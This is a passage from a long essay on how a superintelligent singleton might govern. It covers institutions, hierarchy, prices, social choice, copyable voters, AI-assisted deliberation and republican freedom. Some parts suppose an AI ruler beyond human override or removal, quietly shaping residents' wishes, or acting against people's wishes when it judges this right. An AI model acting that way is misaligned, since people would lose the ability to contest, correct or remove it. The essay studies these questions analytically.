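Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the human side of this contrast. The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that there is little evidence that individuals in small societies punish strangers at a loss to themselves. These societies rely more on gossip and on sanctions imposed by the whole group, like those Boehm recorded against domineering men. In either case, people enforce rules on behalf of others, which they can do because they share an idea of what the rule is.

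### How a person comes to hold an office

The philosopher John Searle described many of the things that human institutions create with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". His standard example in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) is money. A piece of paper from the government's printer (X) counts as a dollar (Y) in the United States (C). The paper can buy things because people accept it as money, not because of its physical properties, and it would stop working if they stopped accepting it.

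Searle also imagines a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. At first the wall keeps outsiders out because it is too high to climb. Over the years it crumbles into a line of stones that anyone could step across. If everyone still treats the line as a boundary, it counts as a border and continues to keep outsiders out.

Offices have the same structure. Marks on paper count as votes, the person with the most votes counts as the mayor, and the mayor's signature counts as a permit. An office is a position whose powers and duties outlast its holder. If a mayor dies, the town has a vacancy, and everyone knows roughly what the next mayor may do. When the chimpanzee Luit died, he left no post to fill, so Nikkie and Yeroen still had to settle their ranks between themselves. An office also limits its holder, so a mayor can sign a building permit but can't take a neighbour's car.

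Property and taxation rest on the same kind of acceptance. A low-ranking monkey can sometimes keep the food it is holding, but it can't own a distant tree. A person can own land he has never visited because others accept an entry in a register as ownership, and a tax collector can use the register to work out what the owner owes. Most of the oldest known written tablets, from the Mesopotamian city of Uruk, are accounts.

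One objection to Searle's formula is that some institutional facts have no physical X. The philosopher Barry Smith pointed out that no physical object counts as the money in a bank account, since the bank holds only a record of it. In later work Searle treated his formula as one case of a more general principle, that people can create a status by declaring it and then acting accordingly. Records matter more in such cases because people have no other way to know what the status is.

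Under a singleton, people could still have mayors and money as long as they accepted them. The singleton itself would need few offices. If the machine that runs the sluices and the machine that repairs the bridges are parts of one agent, nobody has to define what each may do, and neither post ever falls vacant. But residents would have to know which machines were acting for the singleton. Someone could build a machine that closed the sluices and claimed to have orders, so a seal or some other proof of authority would remain useful in the singleton's dealings with residents.

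### Size, hierarchy and record-keeping

Large human societies tend to have more offices and records than small ones. Turchin, Currie and colleagues measured this in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018), using Seshat, a database of past societies. They sampled 414 societies from 30 regions at 100-year intervals over the last 10,000 years. For each society, they recorded 51 variables and combined them into nine scores. Three scores measure size: total population, territory and the population of the largest settlement. A fourth counts levels of hierarchy in administration, religion, the army and settlements. A fifth, for government, includes professional soldiers, bureaucrats, judges, courts and examinations for officials. The other four cover infrastructure, writing, types of text and money.

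All nine scores rose together, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.88. The team then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted sum of the scores that best preserves the differences between societies. This sum captured about 77 per cent of the variation. The team had expected to need two sums, one for size and hierarchy and another for everything else.

They also left out one world region at a time, fitted a model to the rest of the world, and used it to predict each of the left-out region's scores from its other scores. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the median result ranged from 0.91 for North America to 0.08 for Southeast Asia. The predictions tended to be worst for regions with few cases.

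Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, make the most important criticism. Anybody would expect the measures to rise together, so it is not very surprising that one number summarises them well. That number also hides a sequence in which societies, on average, first grew mainly in population and territory, then improved mainly in writing, money and other ways of handling information, and then grew in size again. Shin and colleagues suggest that a society can become too large for its methods of handling information, and that better methods let it resume growing. The sequence isn't universal, since the middle step occurred in nearly all the Old World regions but not in the Americas.

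Missing data are another concern, because nobody knows how many ranks of official some ancient societies had. Turchin's team filled such gaps with statistical estimates. *Reply to Tosh et al.*, by Currie, Turchin and colleagues, defends this against critics and reports that the results hold up under checks on the estimates. But the way missing data are handled can decide a result. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) describes the 2021 retraction of another Seshat paper, on religion, which had treated missing data as evidence that something was absent. Restricting the analysis to observed data reversed that paper's finding.

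The 2018 result looks sturdier. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, filled the gaps in the data by a different method and still found one dominant component, although it captured only 68 per cent of the variation. They also found that societies of quite different types could have the same score. Size, hierarchy and records do seem to have generally risen together, but it is harder to say exactly how closely.

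Every society in the Seshat database had human administrators, who can supervise only so many people and remember only so much. A singleton could govern billions of residents without middle managers, combining enormous scale with almost no hierarchy, unlike any society in the data. If Shin and colleagues are right that handling information was the bottleneck, a superintelligence would probably remove it.

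### Orders that weaken on the way down

A hierarchy lets a ruler reach many people, but officials at each level can change the orders they pass on. An official may be lazy or corrupt, or may think an order is foolish, and he usually knows more about his district than his superior does. Economists call this an agency problem. It arises whenever someone who acts for another has different aims or knows more.

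Suppose a king orders repairs to every bridge in the country, and the order passes through six levels of officials. Each level carries out 90 per cent of what it receives. The shares that survive are 90, 81, 73, 66, 59 and finally 53 per cent, so the king gets little more than half the repairs he ordered even though every official did nearly all of what he was told. In general, if each level carries out a share *p* and there are *n* levels, the share that arrives is

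*pⁿ*.

The economist Oliver Williamson used this kind of reasoning in 1967 to explain why firms do not grow without limit. The formula treats the levels as independent and assumes that nobody corrects anybody else. It also counts every departure from the order as a loss, although an official who ignores a foolish instruction may be helping the king.

The number of levels depends on how many people one person can supervise. If each official can manage ten others, it takes six levels to reach a million people. If each could manage a hundred, it would take three, and 73 per cent of an order would arrive if each level passed on 90 per cent. A ruler that could supervise a million agents directly would need only one level, so 90 per cent would arrive even if the agents were no more loyal than human officials. A superintelligence might therefore greatly reduce the loss just by supervising more agents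 at once, whether or not they were copies of itself.

A world republic would have the opposite difficulty. Bostrom notes that some kinds of singleton would lose a substantial amount to extra layers of bureaucracy, and that this loss might or might not exceed the gains from coordination. In the example, adding a seventh level would cut the share that arrives from 53 to 48 per cent.

### What faithful officials would make unnecessary

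Governments have developed many ways to limit these losses, including audits. If audits recovered half of what each level loses, each level would pass on 95 per cent, and about 74 per cent of the king's order would survive all six levels. Imperial China chose officials by examination and generally kept them from serving in their home provinces, where they would have had relatives to favour.

If a singleton's officials were faithful copies of itself, they would want what it wants, so they would have no reason to take bribes or hide bad news. Whether copies would stay faithful is a separate question.

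| Institution | How it contains the loss | What use would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Compare officials' reports with what actually happened | Finding honest mistakes and broken equipment |
| Courts | Hear complaints against officials who exceed their powers | Establishing facts and settling residents' disputes |
| Separation of powers | Lets branches with different interests block one another | None between copies with the same goals |
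| Civil-service rules | Select on merit, forbid gifts and protect honest staff from dismissal | Almost none |

Audits would change more than the table suggests. Human auditors are useful partly because they are different people from those they audit and have different training. A copy that checks another copy's work will tend to repeat its mistakes, so a singleton that wanted effective checks would have to give the checker different information or a different method. It might even build auditors that were not copies, which would bring back a little of the agency problem.

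Complaints would also remain useful, because even a faithful copy of the singleton can misjudge how closing a bridge will affect the village beyond it, and the villagers are most likely to notice. Human officials have reasons to suppress complaints that make them look bad, but a copy that shared the singleton's goals would want to hear them, provided those goals included the villagers' welfare.

Faithful officials solve the delegation problem only between the ruler and its staff. In a democracy, the chain of delegation begins with the voters, who delegate to representatives, who delegate to ministers. If everyone below the ruler were a perfect copy of it, they would carry out exactly what the singleton wanted. But if that differed from what the residents or the makers wanted, the whole loss would occur at the first step, between them and the singleton, and none of the institutions in the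 table could recover it. Staff who carry out orders imperfectly also do less harm when the order is a bad one, and human staff may also refuse outright.

### From background conditions to full direction

Residents would see more of this machinery under a singleton that tries to do more. Bostrom describes a minimal singleton that enforces background conditions and is nearly undetectable. He adds that it might deliberately increase the variety of the agents within it if variety helped it achieve its goals.

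In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Sebastian Hagen suggested that a singleton might enforce only a few prohibitions, such as those on murder and torture. Or it might let human development run its normal course and block only existential catastrophes, such as the release of a hostile AI. He thought it could do that without attacking anyone, by sabotaging the AI project's hardware or containing the resulting AI.

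A singleton that seldom intervenes may still have to watch people closely. To stop a hostile AI in time, it must know roughly what people are running on every large computer. People might live their whole lives without the singleton intervening and yet have less privacy than the subjects of any police state. Whether this counts as light rule depends on whether one objects to surveillance itself or only to interference.

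In the same discussion, Diego Caleiro proposed an even narrower singleton, one that can check abrupt changes in evolution "and nothing else". He worried that groups which devote everything to growth will crowd out groups that spend some of their resources on other things. Suppose two groups start at the same size. One grows by 3 per cent a year, and the other by 2 per cent because it spends part of its income on festivals. After a thousand years, the first is about 17,000 times as large as the second. Caleiro thought that a singleton which prevented this would protect flamboyant displays, and possibly happiness and consciousness.

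The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a singleton with such limited capacity "would not be very important", and that he wasn't sure what it would mean. He disagreed with Caleiro about how the future would go and why it might contain anything valuable. Another participant quoted an essay in which Christiano said he expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present. If that is right, people may look after what they value without a guardian to protect it from selection.

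Christiano's doubt about what the proposal means seems well founded. In the example, the singleton would have to restrain the faster-growing group by taxing it, restricting its births or limiting its land, and do the same to every group that found a new way to grow, for as long as the arrangement lasted. These are some of the largest powers a government can have, so a singleton with one narrow purpose could still need to interfere deeply. Christiano's other complaint, though, depends on his optimism, because preventing selection would matter a great deal if it really does threaten most of what people care about.

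A more controlling singleton might run hospitals and railways but let people choose their own work. The most controlling kind would tell each resident where to live and what to do each morning. It would hardly need general rules, because it could issue a separate instruction for every case.

Human institutions would last longest under a singleton that intervened least. If it only prevented catastrophes, residents would still have to govern themselves, and their officials would be as fallible as ever. They would therefore need audits, courts and civil-service rules for the same reasons as now, even though the singleton itself would not. Residents would need none of these institutions if the singleton directed everything.

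How much a singleton controlled would depend on its goals, and some goals would lead it to keep increasing its control. If it wanted to minimise accidental deaths, it would have a reason to ban mountaineering, then motorcycles, and perhaps even ladders. It would be more likely to limit its control if it valued residents' running their own lives as an end in itself.

### Property without independent protection

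Suppose a resident owns an orchard. No court or army could stop the singleton from taking it tomorrow, so her ownership, like everyone else's, depends on the singleton's whim. On one view, this makes wealth and ownership meaningless under a singleton, because people have only what the singleton has decided they should have.

Wealth would give a resident no power over a singleton that could confiscate it without losing anything. Property would probably still serve its other purposes. The owner of an orchard, for example, could still keep out her neighbours, sell the fruit and leave the land to her children, for as long as the singleton enforced those rights.

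Whether a farmer plants trees depends on how likely she is to keep them. If the trees take ten years to bear fruit and she faces a 5 per cent chance of seizure each year, she has about a 60 per cent chance of keeping them that long. If the annual risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 99 per cent. A singleton with steady habits could therefore offer more secure property than many human governments, although all of them have courts and most have constitutions. Its power to seize property at will would be a problem mainly if it used that power unpredictably.

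The legal philosopher Lon Fuller explains why a ruler might want to behave predictably. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he describes law as "the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules". He argues that people can follow rules only if the ruler publishes them, makes them clear and possible to obey, doesn't apply them to past acts, doesn't change them too often and sticks to them in practice. Fuller later distinguished law, which gives citizens a stable framework for pursuing their own purposes, from managerial direction, which tells subordinates how to serve the manager's purposes.

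Nobody could force a singleton to meet Fuller's conditions. It would have a reason to meet them if it wanted residents to make plans, because someone planting an orchard, for example, couldn't plan around a rule that changed every week. If it only wanted residents to obey, direct instructions would work better than rules.

A singleton that did not need the money might still tax people to discourage waste, to share wealth among them or, as in Caleiro's proposal, to slow down groups that grew too fast. Caleiro also argued that something counts as money only if distinct agents trade it. Copies of a singleton that passed steel to one another would therefore not be buying and selling. Any remaining money would circulate among residents, or between them and the singleton.

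### Whether a superintelligence would need prices

A singleton that knew enough might seem to have no use for markets. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument that no planner could know enough. Much of the knowledge an economy uses concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is sailing half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and a good deal of it is out of date before it could reach a central office.

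Hayek thought that prices solve this problem. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and people all over the world start to use less of it. Hardly any of them need to know why tin has become scarcer, because they can adjust to the price alone.

The part of the argument about gathering and processing information looks weak against a superintelligence. It could use sensors to find every half-empty ship and work out the best cargo for each far faster than a human broker. The socialist economist Oskar Lange claimed in the 1960s that computers had made the market obsolete as a calculating device. This was far from true then, but a sufficiently capable planner might make it true. The difficulty could return if the residents included billions of fast artificial minds, since each would create new circumstances of time and place. It would return in full only if their combined thinking rivalled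 the singleton's.

Knowledge of what people want is harder to collect. Residents may not know how much they want something until they have to give up something else for it, and they may lie. Suppose a singleton has one spare unit of water, which is worth 70 to one town and 50 to another. If it asks the towns how much they value the water, each has a reason to exaggerate. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described a remedy, an auction in which the higher bidder wins but pays the other's bid. If both towns bid truthfully, the first wins, pays 50 and gains 20. If the second town bids 80 instead, it wins but pays 70 for water worth 50 to it, so it does best to bid truthfully.

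The singleton in this example uses a price because it could have any amount of computing power and still not know which town was exaggerating. Bids also reflect wealth, so the singleton might first give the towns equal budgets. It could do without prices if it could read residents' minds or accurately predict their choices, which a superintelligence might be able to do. Hayek's argument would then fail as a claim about what the planner can know.

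Even if the singleton knew everything, the residents would not, so they would still need published rules and prices to make their own decisions. A baker thinking of opening a second shop could use prices to compare flour, rent and wages, and rules to know what she could count on next year. The singleton could instead tell her whether to open the shop, and its advice would probably be better than her own judgement. But without rules or prices, she could do little except follow that advice, because she would have no way to work out an alternative.

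## Joint decisions among those who disagree

Rules and prices let people make their own choices, but some choices have to be the same for everyone. A river either has a dam or it doesn't, whatever the people along it prefer. Animals that live in groups face a simpler version of this problem whenever they have to move together.

### How animals decide where to go

When a strong honeybee colony divides in late spring, the queen leaves with about half the workers. The swarm, which can number 10,000 bees, hangs from a branch while a few hundred scouts search for a hollow tree. A scout that finds one flies back and performs a waggle dance. The angle and length of her run give the direction and distance of the site. She repeats the run many more times for a good site than for a mediocre one, so good sites attract more visitors.

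Swarming bees seem to settle on a nest site when a quorum, meaning a sufficient number of scouts, is present there, even if the dancing scouts still disagree. The dances usually converge on one site shortly before the swarm leaves, but Seeley, Visscher and Passino reported in American Scientist in 2006 that swarms can leave without this agreement. On a nearly treeless island off Maine, they offered each swarm two identical, excellent nest boxes. The swarms routinely left while scouts were still dancing strongly for both, and they began preparing for flight once 15 or more scouts were at one box together. To test whether the quorum mattered, the researchers put five identical boxes side by side, which spread the scouts out and delayed the build-up at any single box. Four swarms took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 when there was only one box.

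The method also produces good choices. Nearly every swarm offered four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box chose the large one, although scouts never found it first. But the scouts have little to disagree about, because they all need a good home and differ mainly in which sites they have seen.

Baboons have more reason to disagree, since a hungry animal and a tired one may want different things. In 2015 Ariana Strandburg-Peshkin, Damien Farine and their colleagues published a study of a wild troop in which most members wore GPS collars. According to Oxford University's *Baboon troop movements are 'democratic'*, the troop took a middle course when animals tried to lead it in directions less than 90 degrees apart. When the angle was larger, it went the way the majority had chosen. High-ranking baboons had no special influence.

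That result came from a single troop, but a very different species behaves similarly. Papageorgiou, Nyaguthii and Farine (2024), in *Compromise or choose*, applied the same method to two groups of vulturine guineafowl, a ground-feeding African bird, and found the same switch from compromise to majority choice. Males had slightly more influence. A follower choosing between a male and a female that pulled in different directions went with the male about 55 per cent of the time. Full equality is probably unusual, since Conradt and Roper (2010), in *Consensus decisions*, note that in most recorded cases several particular animals decide for the group, as the scouts do for a swarm.

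### When a group does better without a leader

Conradt and Roper had earlier modelled what a group gains by sharing decisions. Suppose five animals graze together and would like to stop after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90 minutes, and each minute too early or too late is equally bad for an animal. If they stop as soon as a majority wants to, at 30 minutes, they miss their preferred times by a total of 100 minutes. If the animal that prefers 90 minutes decides for the group, the total is 260. The average over all five possible despots is 144. Stopping at the middle time always gives the lowest total, so shared decisions help mainly because they avoid extremes.

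A leader who knows more than the others may still be worth following. Suppose the animals all want much the same thing and disagree mainly because each misjudges the best time to stop. The group then does better to follow an experienced leader than to vote if

*σ*ₗ < 1.25 *σ* / √*n*,

where *σ*ₗ is the leader's typical error, *σ* is the typical error of the others and *n* is the size of the group. In a group of 25, the leader's error has to be less than a quarter of everyone else's. Errors partly cancel out in a vote, so a larger group needs a better leader.

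A superintelligence would probably pass this test on most questions of fact. It could also avoid the despot's other fault of stopping when it has had enough itself, and instead stop at the time that suits the others best. So neither of the model's arguments for sharing decisions applies to a well-informed singleton that wants to serve the group.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a related argument for human democracy, that many people who think differently will together outperform any expert. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) points out that her argument assumes minds of broadly the same kind, and that nobody has shown it holds against a mind whose abilities are unlike those of any human group. If democracy were only a way of finding good answers, a superintelligence might make it obsolete.

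The animal cases are a poor guide to what else democracy might be for, because the animals are mostly deciding where to go and when to leave, and the baboons that get their way owe nothing to those that wanted to go somewhere else.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

People also decide together what they owe one another. A town meeting can vote to build a dam, tax the farmers who will benefit, compensate a family whose land will flood, and change who may vote at the next meeting. People can argue before they vote, and some will change their minds. They can also elect representatives, which lets millions of people who never meet reach one decision. All of this requires some rule for turning many opinions into one result.

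In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule can have every property we might reasonably want. The problem is easiest to see with majority voting. Suppose three residents rank three policies for a river.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Dam | Sluice | Free river |
| Ben | Sluice | Free river | Dam |
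| Cal | Free river | Dam | Sluice |

Ann and Cal prefer the dam to the sluice. Ann and Ben prefer the sluice to a free river, and Ben and Cal prefer a free river to the dam. Whichever policy the town adopts, two of the three residents would prefer one of the other policies. If the town votes on two policies at a time and drops the loser, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner.

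Arrow showed that changing the voting rule cannot remove every difficulty of this kind. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He required that the group prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. The only rules that satisfy these conditions make one person a dictator, whose strict preferences become the group's whatever everyone else wants.

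The theorem does not show that voting is pointless or that groups usually go round in circles. If the options lie along a line, like the possible heights of a dam, and each person likes a height less the further it is from their favourite, then the middle voter's favourite beats every other height in a majority vote. The grazing animals had preferences of this kind. Discussion may help people to form such preferences. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) found in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* that talking an issue over tended to bring participants' rankings closer to this pattern.

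Arrow's theorem would apply even to a superintelligence if it used only people's rankings of the options. But rankings leave out how much people care. Ann may only slightly prefer the dam to the sluice, while Ben would lose his livelihood if the town built the dam. A ruler that could measure such differences could use information that the theorem excludes.

### Adding up residents' wishes

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed what a ruler with this extra information would have to do. Suppose that each resident has consistent preferences, including preferences between gambles, so that a number called a utility can represent how good each outcome is for that resident. Suppose the ruler's own preferences are consistent in the same way, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever every resident is. Then it must rank policies by a weighted sum of the residents' utilities:

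*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *wₙuₙ*.

Here *u*₁ is the first resident's utility, *w*₁ is the weight the ruler gives it, and so on for all *n* residents. If the ruler also favours every change that helps someone and hurts no one, all the weights are positive. The theorem doesn't determine how large each weight should be.

The choice of weights can determine which option wins. Suppose farmers want a dam and fishers want a free-flowing river, and a sluice that opens in the spawning season would suit both fairly well. The table shows invented utilities, with each group counted as a single resident, and the weighted sums under three sets of weights, each adding up to 1.

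| Policy | Farmers' utility | Fishers' utility | Sum if farmers' weight is 0.5 | Sum if it is 0.8 | Sum if it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 10 | 0 | 5.0 | **8.0** | 2.0 |
| Sluice | 7 | 6 | **6.5** | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Free river | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 2.8 | **8.2** |

The singleton builds the dam if the farmers' weight is above two-thirds, leaves the river alone if it is below 0.4, and builds the sluice if it is in between. Everyone's wishes are the same in every column, and the singleton is right about the river in each. Residents who used to argue about the dam would therefore have good reason to argue about the weights.

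Even if the singleton were told to weight both groups equally, people could still disagree about how to compare their utility scales. Both scales in the table run from 0 to 10, but nothing in the farmers' choices shows that their 10 is as large a benefit as the fishers' 10. If the farmers face ruin without a dam and the fishers would only earn less with one, it might be right to triple all the farmers' numbers. That has the same effect as tripling their weight, and the singleton would build the dam. A superintelligence that understood brains might compare people's gains far better than any economist, but it would first have to decide what counts as the same amount of benefit in two different minds.

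The result also depends on who is included. With 60 farmers and 40 fishers who all count equally, the farmers' weight is 0.6 and the singleton builds the sluice. If it also counts 30 seasonal labourers who want what the farmers want, the two groups' combined weight is 0.69 and it builds the dam. The singleton would also have to decide whether to count children, future generations, animals and artificial minds. People have fought for centuries over who gets to vote, and a singleton would have to settle who counts before it could calculate these weights.

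Some people would reject the formula itself. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond imagined a choice between giving a benefit to one person for certain and tossing a coin between two people who would gain equally from it. If the two people have equal weights, the weighted sum is the same either way, but many people think tossing the coin is fairer. A singleton that agreed with them would have to give up one of Harsanyi's conditions.

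### What wiser residents would want

A singleton could base its decisions on what people would want if they understood more, rather than on what they want now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to treat the goals of a superintelligence as a technical problem, proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The machine would work out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Yudkowsky intended this as a starting point, which could itself be replaced if the extrapolated wishes favored something else.

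The idea works best when disagreement comes from mistakes. If the fishers oppose the dam only because they wrongly believe it will kill the salmon, better information will settle the dispute. But if they are right about the salmon, knowing more will not give them a reason to want the dam.

The main objection to acting on what people would want if they were wiser and better informed is that they might still disagree. Two such people could put different values on a wild river. If the singleton does nothing whenever people differ, it may leave the most important disputes unsettled, and doing nothing favours whoever prefers the present arrangement. If it acts anyway, it must again decide how much weight to give each person's wishes. The result may also depend on how people become better informed. A person who meets one set of arguments first may end up with different values from someone who meets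 them last, and the singleton would have to choose the order.

Yudkowsky started from the humans alive at the time, reasoning that if other minds deserve consideration, wiser humans would want to give it. He may be right, but those other minds would have to rely on the conscience of a group they don't belong to. Human residents would have a similar complaint. A fisher who hears that a wiser version of himself supports the dam has no way to check, and he himself hasn't agreed to it.

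### Voters who can copy themselves

Majority voting becomes harder when residents can copy themselves at will. Suppose 100 artificial residents are about to vote on the dam, with 60 in favour and 40 against. If each of the 40 makes one copy of itself before the vote, the opponents win by 80 to 60. If the supporters then do the same, they win by 120 to 80. The copying ends only when one side runs out of computers to run its copies on, so the side that owns more hardware wins the vote.

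A human group could try to outvote its neighbours by having more children, but this takes about twenty years and the children may disagree with their parents. If a mind could be copied, the copy could vote the same day, and at first it would want exactly what the original wants.

Even without elections, a singleton that simply tried to do the most good for its residents would reward those who copied themselves fastest. If it counts every mind equally in a weighted sum, and each of the 40 fishers from the earlier example makes two copies, there are 120 fishers to 60 farmers. The farmers' weight falls to one-third, and the singleton leaves the river free.

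Each remedy would limit someone's vote or freedom to reproduce. The singleton could make an original and its copies share a single vote, but two copies that had lived apart for twenty years, with different work and different friends, would have only half a vote each. It could freeze the electoral roll, which would shut out every mind created later. Or it could license copying, which would mean controlling who may reproduce. A singleton could enforce any of these rules better than a human government could, since it would be in a good position to know which minds were running where, but it would still have to choose one.

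The most detailed proposals on such questions are in Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022). They argue that once minds can multiply cheaply, a society will have to modify either the rule of one person, one vote or the freedom to reproduce. They also suggest storing copies of early AI systems, so that a later, better-informed society could make amends to any that people had treated badly.

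Their earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), considers artificial minds that could get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. Maximising an unweighted sum of well-being would give such minds nearly everything. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a compromise might require surprisingly little sacrifice. If the digital minds received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent, the digital minds would have almost as much as if they had everything. Humans could be rich too if the economy had grown enough. After millionfold growth, their 0.01 per cent would be a hundred times today's entire economy.

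This answer is persuasive for goods that people can divide and eventually have enough of, but much less so for collective decisions. A group with 0.01 per cent of both the wealth and the votes may live splendidly, but it will be outvoted whenever the majority wants something else.

### What AI-assisted deliberation has shown

There is some evidence on whether machines can help people who disagree to decide together. The best-known experiment, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024), tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups in the United Kingdom gave written opinions on contested public questions. A language model drafted several statements meant to express each group's common view, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. Members then criticised the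 winning statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and opinions within the groups moved closer together.

The machine needed a voting rule to choose among its drafts, so Arrow's problem still applied. The participants also had little to lose by agreeing, because the statements weren't binding. Finding a statement that farmers and fishers can both accept is easier than getting either group to give up water.

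Later projects have moved closer to real government. In early 2025, officials around Bowling Green, Kentucky, invited residents to propose and vote on ideas for the area's future, and used AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit to sort them. The organisers reported that nearly 8,000 people took part and that at least 80 per cent of voters agreed on more than half of roughly 4,000 ideas. This shows that people agree on a good deal when asked, though ideas are easier to support when nobody has to choose between them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), which reports on a workshop in Seoul, describes a Japanese party called Team Mirai that collects citizens' problems through an AI chatbot and turns them into legislation. This goes further than a consultation because the party has seats in parliament and can act on what it hears.

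Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, made a more ambitious case in March 2026. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, he compares AI to the printing press, which made information easier to get and helped people demand a different kind of government. He uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens and their representatives understand trade-offs, contest power and act more effectively, not a machine that rules. Each person might have an AI delegate that reads council minutes, files objections, claims unpaid benefits and monitors what elected representatives do between elections.

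This could reduce the agency problem between voters and representatives, which exists largely because voters don't have time to check on their representatives. But Hall reports that present delegates perform badly. In one of his experiments, AI recommendations on shareholder votes matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could easily reverse them. In another, agents that did repetitive, grinding work more often took on the persona of aggrieved Marxists. When Hall asked a set of agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they achieved almost nothing else.

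Better models may fix most of these faults. Ownership is a more lasting problem, because a delegate depends on the company that runs it. Hall asks what would happen if a citizen told his delegate to file a complaint against that company. Under a singleton, every delegate might run on systems the singleton controls, and the complaint might be against the singleton itself. Hall wants technical guarantees that a delegate follows its user, and a legal duty like a trustee's to back them. These protections would help while courts and rival companies could enforce them against the owner, but nobody could do that if the owner were a singleton.

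Hall also concedes that many political problems come from conflicts of values that "no amount of intelligence can undo". Excellent delegates for the farmers and the fishers might find a middle option like the sluice faster than a town meeting would, but if none existed, they would only state the conflict more clearly.

### Being consulted and having power

Even if the delegates worked perfectly, and the singleton consulted residents on every question and always did what they decided, it could stop listening whenever it liked. The residents would therefore still be like the slave of Pettit's kind master. Pettit's standard for freedom, non-domination, allows public power only if the people under it can effectively contest its decisions and jointly control those who hold it.

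*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) ties freedom to not depending on another's will, and distinguishes this from self-sufficiency. A farmer who depends on rain has no master, even though a drought can ruin her farm as thoroughly as a ruler can. But if a singleton controls the water, she has a master.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this idea to superintelligence in 2023. He argued that even a friendly one would make people its pets, because citizens' final check on a government is their ability to overthrow it, and they could not overthrow a superintelligence. Rost adds that the usual republican remedies, such as better oversight and replacing officials, would not work, because they fix badly designed institutions, and here the domination comes from the gap in ability between people and the superintelligence. Rost's conclusion is about a superintelligence with a limited mandate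 and a formal override, so it applies more strongly to a singleton that has neither.

Consultation could become hollow in a less obvious way if the ruler influenced what people wanted. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms affect behaviour and thought without people noticing, and that users have little power over them. A singleton might spend years shaping residents' wishes and then always follow them. It could also publish the weights it says it gives to farmers and fishers, but residents might be unable to tell whether it used them. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, whose view Rost discusses, would consider that a serious failing, because he holds that democratic institutions must treat people as equals in a way they can recognise.

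In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow that some domination may be worth accepting. He observes that a perfectly good God would dominate people in the sense Sparrow objects to, since nobody could remove God either. Anyone who would still be glad if such a God existed must think that complete non-domination isn't always worth having. Luck also imagines a future humanity that has grown decadent and decides to destroy alien civilisations. A friendly machine would prevent this, but only if it could act against people's wishes. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with a ruler that interferes only when it is right to do so.

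The example shows that an absolute human veto could be terrible. It is weaker evidence about ordinary rule, because almost any theory of government allows someone to prevent a massacre. Luck also compares a superintelligence to parents, who dominate their children for good reasons, but he admits that adults lack the special vulnerability that justifies parents' dominance. The larger difficulty is that the singleton would decide when interference was right. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* that relying on such a ruler is highly problematic if people understand how it works and even more so if they don't.

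A stronger reply draws on Pettit's own theory, since he also condemns domination by private people, such as a violent husband or an employer who can ruin his workers. Human governments have never managed to end this, but a singleton could protect everyone from everyone else. That might greatly increase the freedom of a resident who now lives in fear of a landlord or a local gang. Since Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, one might think this protection worth living under a singleton's power. But the gang's victim can sometimes move away or call the police. A singleton would replace her several masters, whose power is limited, and its own power over her would have no limits, so whether she was better off would depend on how it treated her.

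Voters can remove a government together, and politicians know this. Defenders of a singleton can say that an ordinary voter has hardly any power to lose, because one vote among 50 million almost never changes the result of an election. A resident whose opinion the singleton sought every day might influence far more decisions than a voter does now. But she and all her neighbours together could not make the singleton do anything it had decided against.

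## Whether a single agent has politics inside it

Residents who cannot outvote or overthrow a singleton might still benefit if its parts disagreed with each other. A superintelligence would probably consist of many copies and specialised parts, running on computers in many places. A town that wanted more water could then look for a part that took its side. A unitary singleton would have no such part. Whether one exists depends on whether the parts form one agent or a society of agents. Biologists have studied a similar question about bodies and beehives.

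### How many organisms became one

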